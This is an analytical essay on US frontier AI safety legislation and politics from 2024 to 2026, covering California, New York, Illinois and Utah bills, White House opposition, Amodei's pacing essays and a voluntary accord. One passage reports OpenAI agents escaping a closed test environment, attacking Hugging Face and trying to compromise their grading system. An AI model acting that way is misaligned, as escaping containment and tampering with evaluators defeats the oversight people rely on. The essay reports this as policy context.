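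Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he preferred SB 53. In 2024 he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 is no broader, since its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) did not mention this concern. He credited a report he had commissioned from AI experts after the veto, and wrote that California's example was especially important while the country had no comprehensive federal policy. The two bills differed most in how much they required of developers, so SB 1047's severity, or the industry's dislike of it, probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggested.

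Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the experts behind the report. In a joint statement in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), she and two colleagues welcomed the law as a move towards the "trust but verify" principles they had recommended. Li had feared that SB 1047 would restrict open models. SB 53 gave her less reason to worry because it does not hold developers responsible for what other people do with their models.

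The companies were also more receptive to SB 53, to varying degrees. Wiener approached the large developers directly this time, and OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report reposted on a blog. Anthropic, which had offered SB 1047 only cautious support, backed SB 53 shortly before the session ended. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI did not endorse it. OpenAI may still have disliked the bill, but its response was milder than in August 2024, when it wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047.

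### New York's compromise

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill earlier in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have prohibited developers from releasing unsafe models, which put it close to the border between moderate and maximalist proposals. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

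The sponsors refused at first, then bargained. Hochul's draft gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, but the final deal gives them 72 hours and also covers incidents they reasonably believe have happened. Developers must describe their safety measures in more detail, and a new state office will oversee them. In return, the sponsors gave up the ban on unsafe releases and agreed that the law would cover companies based on their revenue, rather than the cost of computation as in their own bill. That change may exempt some Chinese developers and well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

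The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that negotiators removed an annual audit requirement after heavy influence from industry. According to Capitol News Illinois, New York still requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to be covered. Either way, the deal was weaker on audits than SB 1047 was.

Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, and the legislature enacted the agreed changes the following spring. The state Senate passed them 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The IAPP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the number of different rules companies must follow.

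New York shows how a strict bill can help a milder one. Bores and Gounardes first proposed a stricter bill than Hochul would accept and ended up with a law slightly stronger than California's. If they had started with SB 53's text, they might have had nothing to trade for the shorter reporting deadline. The tactic worked partly because Hochul wanted an agreement, since a governor content with no law could have vetoed the bill.

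Bores also told City & State that some in the industry had called SB 53 the ceiling on AI safety rules, but that the deal proved it was "merely a first step". A suspicious official might have seized on that remark. Legislators had good reason to expect further demands, yet all but one of the state senators who voted on the amendments approved them.

### Audits return in Illinois

Illinois adopted one of the main requirements Wiener had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Most of SB 315 applies from January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

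The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Lofgren had made a similar complaint in 2024, that California wanted to require tests before the science was ready. TechNet's objection persuaded few Illinois legislators.

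OpenAI's support is surprising because it had opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety. In April 2026 its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI already had to comply with California's law, so a similar law in another state would add little to its costs. New York and Illinois are therefore not fully independent tests of whether companies accept mild rules, except on the annual audit, which was a new cost.

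The audits also check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, which could itself be poor. Like Bores, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, was open about wanting more. He told Dougherty that outside evaluators should next judge the risks of the models themselves and when they are ready for release. If evaluators could prevent a release, that would amount to a form of licensing.

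In September 2026 Newsom signed another California bill, SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI models. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that it put one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel into law. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Because the SB 813 scheme is voluntary, its passage is weak evidence of whether developers would accept a binding duty.

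| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2025–26) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Safety protocol, precautions, shutdown ability, yearly audit | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | More detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audit |
| Liability | Lawsuits for lack of reasonable care, fines tied to the cost of computing power | Civil penalties for breaking the law's own rules | Civil penalties, lower than in the original bill | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
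| Industry position | OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz against, Anthropic cautiously for | Anthropic for, OpenAI and Meta not publicly against | OpenAI and Anthropic for | OpenAI and Anthropic for, TechNet against the audits |
| Governor | Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it | Hochul signed it after a rewrite | Pritzker signed it |
| Federal reaction | Eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto | White House criticism in a leaked draft order | Trump's order against state AI laws a week before the signing | Trump administration opposed to all such state laws |

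### Washington's campaign against state laws

The attempt to block state AI laws began before any of the milder laws existed. Cruz's ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing both strict and mild AI rules. It also targeted much more than frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

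The vote is equally poor evidence that senators supported frontier safety rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first worked with Cruz on the moratorium and then helped defeat it. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* reports that she later defended state laws at a hearing because they protect musicians and other creative workers. At the same hearing, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration did "not believe in allowing this patchwork to go forward". Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) recounts that Congress again declined to pass a moratorium in late 2025, when supporters wanted it in the annual defence bill.

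Cruz's argument applies better to strict proposals than to mild ones. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he blamed Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" for killing its technology industry. None of the milder state laws requires prior approval. If Cruz cared mainly about prior approval, he could have exempted disclosure laws from his moratorium, but he did not.

In a draft executive order leaked in November 2025, Trump administration officials called California's new safety law "complex and burdensome" and said that it rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, according to TechRadar's *Trump administration wants to use federal power to challenge state AI laws*. They objected to the law's rationale as well as its burden, and people who consider a danger imaginary will see little point in even a light duty to report on it.

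The order that Trump signed on 11 December no longer mentioned SB 53. The only state law it named was Colorado's AI Act (DLA Piper, 2025). Trump complained that the Act's rules against discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. He also set up the Justice Department task force and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) still listed SB 53 among the laws that the order could affect.

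Officials may have removed the criticism of SB 53 because the law was mild, or because discrimination rules were an easier target for a Republican White House. After Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

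### The memo to Utah

The best evidence that the White House opposed even mild safety rules comes from Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill, pointed out that it created no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue. The news site PYMNTS reported that a committee had unanimously approved the bill.

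On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and gives no further reason. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no changes could save the bill.

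Fiefia's arguments had little in common with Yudkowsky's. In the floor debate, he talked about a teenager who, he said, had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House majority leader then set the bill aside and that it never received a final vote. The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked.

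The word "unfixable" suggests that officials objected to any such state law, because if they had disliked only the bill's severity, they could have asked Fiefia to shorten it or lower the penalties. The equal-hostility explanation predicts such an objection, although officials might also have accepted similar duties in a federal law. The memo does not show whether maximalist demands had influenced them.

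The memo is harder to defend because Trump had promised in his December order that his proposed national framework would leave state child safety laws alone. Fiefia's bill dealt partly with child safety, but the White House did not offer to accept that part.

### Sacks, Clark and the super PACs

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that compared AI systems to mysterious creatures and argued that some fear of them was appropriate. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

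Anthropic had just backed a disclosure law whose main duties did not apply to companies with revenue below $500 million, so most start-ups had little to fear from it. Sacks's charge therefore supports the view that moderate proposals attract the same accusations as drastic ones. But he was also reacting to Clark's alarming essay, so it is unclear how much of his hostility was due to the modest rules Anthropic wanted. He might have been less annoyed by a company that supported the same law without talking about fear.

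When Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Newsday (2026) attributes the spending to anger at Bores's AI legislation.

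Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, he had 35 per cent to Micah Lasher's 39, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The spending may have made the difference in such a close race, but Lasher also had the support of Nadler, the retiring congressman. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple victory for the super PAC or a sign that future candidates would avoid AI safety.

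The campaign is limited evidence of hostility to mild laws, because Leading the Future chose Bores as a target in November 2025, when his bill still prohibited unsafe releases. The group kept spending after Hochul removed the ban, which suggests the amendments did not satisfy it, though by then it may also have wanted to warn other legislators.

OpenAI supported the amended RAISE Act while Brockman, one of its founders, helped pay for the campaign against the Act's sponsor. His donations make the company's support for moderate laws look less wholehearted, although they are not company policy. Groups favouring AI safety also spent money on the 2026 elections, nearly $28 million by late June, against $22 million from groups favouring lighter rules, according to figures cited by Fortune (2026).

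### Disclosure in exchange for preemption

Some Republicans in Congress were willing to impose duties on developers if states lost some of their power to do so. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

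These duties were stricter than Utah's or California's, yet a senior House Republican had backed them. An official's attitude to a duty could evidently depend on which government imposed it. The draft also covered harmful actions that an AI system takes without meaningful human oversight, a risk closer to the safety movement's fears than the risks covered by many earlier bills.

The draft still drew opposition. NetChoice, which had also opposed SB 1047, attacked the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", and Republican representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, liked the audits but wanted states to keep the lead. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the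 consumer group Public Citizen called the whole proposal "disastrous" because it would displace state protections and did nothing about discrimination or deepfakes. Of these critics, only NetChoice objected that the safety duties were too heavy.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills for different committees and put the frontier rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could therefore lose control of those laws even though many of the duties would survive.

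The Democrats' victory in November weakened the case for this bargain. Trahan now wants to let stricter state laws stand and to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to Lau and colleagues. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked for a middle course. It wanted the federal government to oversee national and international risks and states to keep their authority over how people use AI, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported.

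### Why the milder bills passed

How strict a bill was clearly mattered to some people. Newsom, Li and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but did not fight SB 53, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after removing its strictest provision. These cases refute the equal-hostility explanation if it means that every opponent would have fought any rule equally hard. The explanation fits the White House much better, because officials there tried to stop a Republican's disclosure bill without suggesting any amendments.

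But the milder bills may have succeeded for reasons other than their mildness, because much else had changed since 2024. Newsom's expert report gave him a respectable reason to sign a frontier safety bill after vetoing one. It also answered part of Lofgren's objection that California was legislating ahead of the evidence. A governor with the same report might have accepted a somewhat stricter bill, though the report recommended transparency and would not necessarily have supported stricter rules.

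Federal policy had also changed. In 2024 California's Democrats could tell Wiener to leave frontier safety to a Democratic administration already working on it. By late 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order, and governors could present state laws as a response to his neglect. When Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act, she wrote that the federal government had no interest in protecting people from AI's harms but she did, according to City & State. Pritzker made a similar complaint about Trump and Congress in July 2026. Some Democratic governors may therefore have signed safety laws partly because Trump opposed such laws.

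AI models had also become more capable, which matters most for Illinois. At the signing of SB 315, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and alluded to Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its hacking abilities. In 2024 Lofgren had called such dangers hypothetical. A legislator who would have rejected annual audits in 2024 might have accepted them in 2026 even if the safety movement's demands had not changed.

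Although it failed to become law, the stricter SB 1047 may have made SB 53 easier to pass by making it look modest, which would contradict the overreach explanation. But California might also have enacted a disclosure law in 2024 if Wiener had proposed one from the start, in which case SB 1047 delayed the law by a year. Nobody tested this, because no comparable disclosure bill reached Newsom that year.

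The White House also became less hostile to some kinds of oversight. In June 2026, only four months after the memo to Utah, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review before release (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin 2026) reports that technology executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were by then asking for a formal federal framework, because they found his case-by-case interventions worse than Biden's proposals.

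Fiefia said at a panel that he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Utah lawmakers are also considering whether to make audits mandatory. If the White House accepts in 2027 the bill it called unfixable in 2026, a change in White House policy will be a more likely reason than new moderation by Fiefia, who asked for little the first time.

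## Requests for a slower pace in 2026 and the White House response

The White House's memo to Utah shows how the administration treated one mild bill. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it also faced calls to ban superintelligence, slow development, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Most of these calls came within a few months of each other, so we can check whether officials reacted more harshly to the larger demands.

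### From a ban to outside evaluators

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, made the most drastic demand. In October 2025 it published a short statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build such a system safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included both Bengio and Steve Bannon, which made the statement hard to dismiss as a left-wing cause.

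Some activists protested publicly to demand a halt. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikes in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India in 2025, including a week-long one outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The strikers were trying to influence the companies, not the government. The head of the protest group PauseAI US said its rallies were often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Officials in Washington could easily have missed these protests.

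By September 2026, Bernie Sanders was already sponsoring a bill to stop the construction of data centres. That month he cited a poll as evidence that Americans wanted to "ban artificial super intelligence and pause the development of AI" until there were clear safety standards, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*.

Requests for slower development came from inside the industry. In July 2026, employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, but that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026).

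He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its competitors.

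According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay sets out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A critic could therefore find a pause in the essay, but only as the last stage of a negotiation that had not begun. The demand for evaluators is moderate because companies could still develop what they liked. Limits on the rate of progress are harder to classify, since they restrict development without stopping it. Overall, the essay asks for more than the state disclosure laws do and much less than the superintelligence statement does.

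### What had changed since 2023

Amodei thought that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He said he changed his mind because companies had begun to use AI to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents in July 2026.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents escaped from a closed environment during a test of hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The firm calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more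 capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

In 2023 officials mostly had to rely on advocates' descriptions of dangers that did not yet exist. By September 2026 they could read about an actual loss of control, so a change in their attitude since 2023 may have had little to do with what advocates were asking for. Comparing officials' reactions to different people and proposals within 2026 is more informative, because the evidence about AI was much the same in each case.

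### "Hoax" and "Trojan horse"

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours. Trump responded two days later in a series of Truth Social posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and climate change as hoaxes and accused Democrats of stirring up the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over".

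Vance called the chief executives' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column critical of Trump. He had similarly complained in 2024 that the companies asking for rules were the ones that would benefit from them. David Sacks said that an "orchestrated media campaign" was trying to alarm the public. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also used the word "orchestrated" to describe the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose public warning had spread widely just before Amodei's essay. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season.

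These replies were mostly about the motives of the people giving the warnings. Trump also objected that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China, but none of the reported replies gives a reason against letting evaluators into AI companies. Trump's position was milder than his tone. In other remarks that week, he accepted that AI might need some regulation and said that the government could set limits, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, a Spanish-language news report.

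Trump also claimed that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. TechRadar objected that the United States has no federal AI regulation. The country has no general AI law, but the administration did have some power over AI companies, as Trump's export controls on Anthropic's models had shown in June.

Chinese officials also disliked the essay, but because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips out of China while the world slowed down. Beijing rejected attempts to curb its technological development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, and a state-backed newspaper accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality.

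### The request for antitrust cover

Amodei also asked the government for an antitrust waiver. If three companies agreed not to train models above a certain size before next summer, even for safety reasons, customers would wait longer for better products. A court could treat the deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, exists to prevent. Holland & Knight note that existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, would only partly protect the companies.

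Ted Cruz opposed a waiver at a Senate hearing in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that pacing would protect large companies from newcomers, because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. The magazine also doubted the evaluators' independence. Amodei had named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

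Demanding more does not make a proposal more vulnerable to the charge that companies are forming a cartel. A law that stopped every large training run would need no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic would be among the losers. Amodei invited the charge by asking for less than a halt while heading a company that would go on selling AI, whereas a charity demanding a ban would largely have escaped it.

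### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after his posts about a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits the companies to making sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as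 OpenAI's agents had done in July.

The outside auditors resemble the evaluators Amodei had asked for, and he later wrote that the accord advocated similar steps. But the accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or standard way of testing, so a company could meet its promise with a fairly lenient audit. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

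During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Days before the agreement, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted Xi's attitude with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". In October, Gizmodo reported, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

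The accord is some evidence that officials are more receptive to mild measures, as the overreach explanation predicts. However, Utah's disclosure bill was mild too, and the White House had called it unfixable. The accord was voluntary, whereas the bill would have bound companies by state law. The administration did not object to compulsion itself, since export controls are compulsory. It seems to have cared less about how much a measure demanded of companies than about whether the president could use or drop it as he liked.

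### One company, four requests

Anthropic's demands grew between September 2025 and November 2026, so different demands from the same speaker can be compared. Until 2026, the company had mostly supported disclosure laws. In June of that year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory tests by qualified third parties and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with unsafe aircraft. This came close to licensing, though it would have covered only the largest developers.

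| What Anthropic supported | Date | Most intrusive part | Reaction from the administration or the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety framework | Sacks accuses the company of "fear-mongering" |
| Framework for advanced AI | June 2026 | Agency can block or withdraw a model | Sacks attacks pre-release testing as a "DMV for AI" |
| First essay on pacing | September 2026 | Coordinated limits on the rate of progress | Trump, Vance and Sacks attack the warnings, but the White House then agrees to voluntary audits |
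| Second essay on pacing | November 2026 | Government can block training as well as release | Conservative commentators accuse Amodei of self-interest |

In August 2026, Sacks attacked a plan, backed by Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for an industry body to test models before release. He compared it to the DMV, the department where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in a queue and that China would win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, traces Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic to May 2025, when he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but that Anthropic exaggerated them to get headlines and had an agenda.

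Sacks thus accused Anthropic of much the same thing when it supported a disclosure law as when it wanted an agency that could keep models off the market. His complaint about queues did address the content of the agency proposal, since companies can publish a safety plan without waiting for approval. But he distrusted Anthropic before it made that proposal, and its support for the more modest disclosure law had not lessened his distrust.

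Trump had his own quarrel with Anthropic. According to TechRadar, the White House had tried to label the company a supply chain risk to national security after it refused to let its models be used for military purposes and mass surveillance. The attempt failed. In the post about guardrails, Trump said Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He criticised AI leaders in general but personally insulted only Amodei, although Altman and Elon Musk had supported the same proposal. Anthropic still signed the accord two weeks later.

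### Party and the election

The June export controls were a drastic measure from an unexpected source. Mike Masnick pointed out on Techdirt that investors who supported Trump had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful AI models. Biden's order had only required reports. When Trump's administration did shut down two models, after Amazon told it about a jailbreak, some of the same investors cheered. These investors evidently cared more about who was restricting AI, and which company suffered, than about how severe the restriction was.

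Trump's posts had an obvious partisan purpose. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and blaming Democrats for the alarm turned a dispute with chief executives into an attack on the other party. This was risky because the Los Angeles Times reported that at least 60 per cent of Americans worried that unchecked AI threatens humanity, and a candidate who called their fear a hoax could lose votes. The accord gave Republicans something to show these voters without a new law.

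The companies also had political reasons to sign. Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* on 2 October that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. That Congress might demand less of companies that had already agreed to a voluntary audit.

### Cruz, Bannon and Sanders

Trump's own party was divided. In September 2026 Cruz said that Coxon's warning concerned him and that AI posed "a catastrophic risk", according to TechRadar. At the hearing where he opposed the antitrust waiver, his advice to the companies was "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't". The Los Angeles Times lists him and Josh Hawley among the Republicans who wanted Congress to take up the issue, against the wishes of House Speaker Mike Johnson.

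Of all the officials in this history, Cruz had the clearest record of citing maximalist demands as an argument against AI rules. Yet he responded to new calls for a slowdown with more worry, not more anger, probably because of what had happened over the summer and because the warnings now came from people who built the technology. This suggests that the earlier demands had not permanently turned him against AI safety. It does not show that he would vote for a frontier safety law, since he had opposed almost every such measure in 2025 and a senator risks very little by expressing concern on television.

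Bannon and Sanders, who agree on little else, both argued for a slower pace at the same conference that month. Sanders called for a pause. Bannon said Americans should not trust anything AI executives told them and argued that "now we need the time to make the right decision". His position makes it harder to explain the White House's hostility by party alone, but he held no office and could say what he liked. Johnson, who needed Trump's goodwill, did not want Congress to take up the subject.

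### The attacks on Altman's home

In April 2026, attackers targeted Sam Altman's home. Violence is different from a radical demand, but opponents can easily link the two by arguing that talk of extinction encourages attacks on AI developers.

Campaigners had also faced this problem in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that violence can tarnish a whole movement's image. Leicht had raised the same danger in his case against building a mass movement.

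Federal policy became slightly more favorable to AI safety in the months after the April attacks. In June Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review, and in September he signed the accord. He, Vance and Sacks denounced the safety campaign that month, but neither Basu nor the Los Angeles Times quotes any of them accusing it of violent extremism. That charge would have been easy to add, especially for Trump, who was already writing about "Traitors". The April attacks may have lost campaigners some sympathy in private, but they had little visible effect on what these officials said and did.

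### After the Democrats' victory

Amodei raised his demands again on 30 November, four weeks after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a federal law that would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks before training it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a dangerous model's training or release. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The proposal belongs with the maximalist ones, although Amodei wanted to keep the ordinary negligence standard instead of strict liability. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

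Amodei's rejection of the pause did not win over his critics on the right. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) acknowledged that he was not asking to stop AI development, but took this as a sign that he wanted rules that would put his associates in charge of the industry. Moderates in the Austrian experiment on climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals, but because Amodei had a company to protect, doing the same gave a hostile reader another reason to suspect him.

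Advocates of a pause were not satisfied either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He thought making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the proposed tests and audits but doubted they would be strict enough. He also wrote that companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, because they had trade secrets to protect.

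Some politicians won office after making drastic demands about AI. William Lawrence, a Democrat who had called for a pause on AI development, won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Many voters were probably worried about electricity bills, so these results are weak evidence of how much support there is for halting frontier training. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on jobs, utility bills and children's safety.

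Members of the new Congress are considering measures that range from incident reports and mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a frontier safety law, its sponsors would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.
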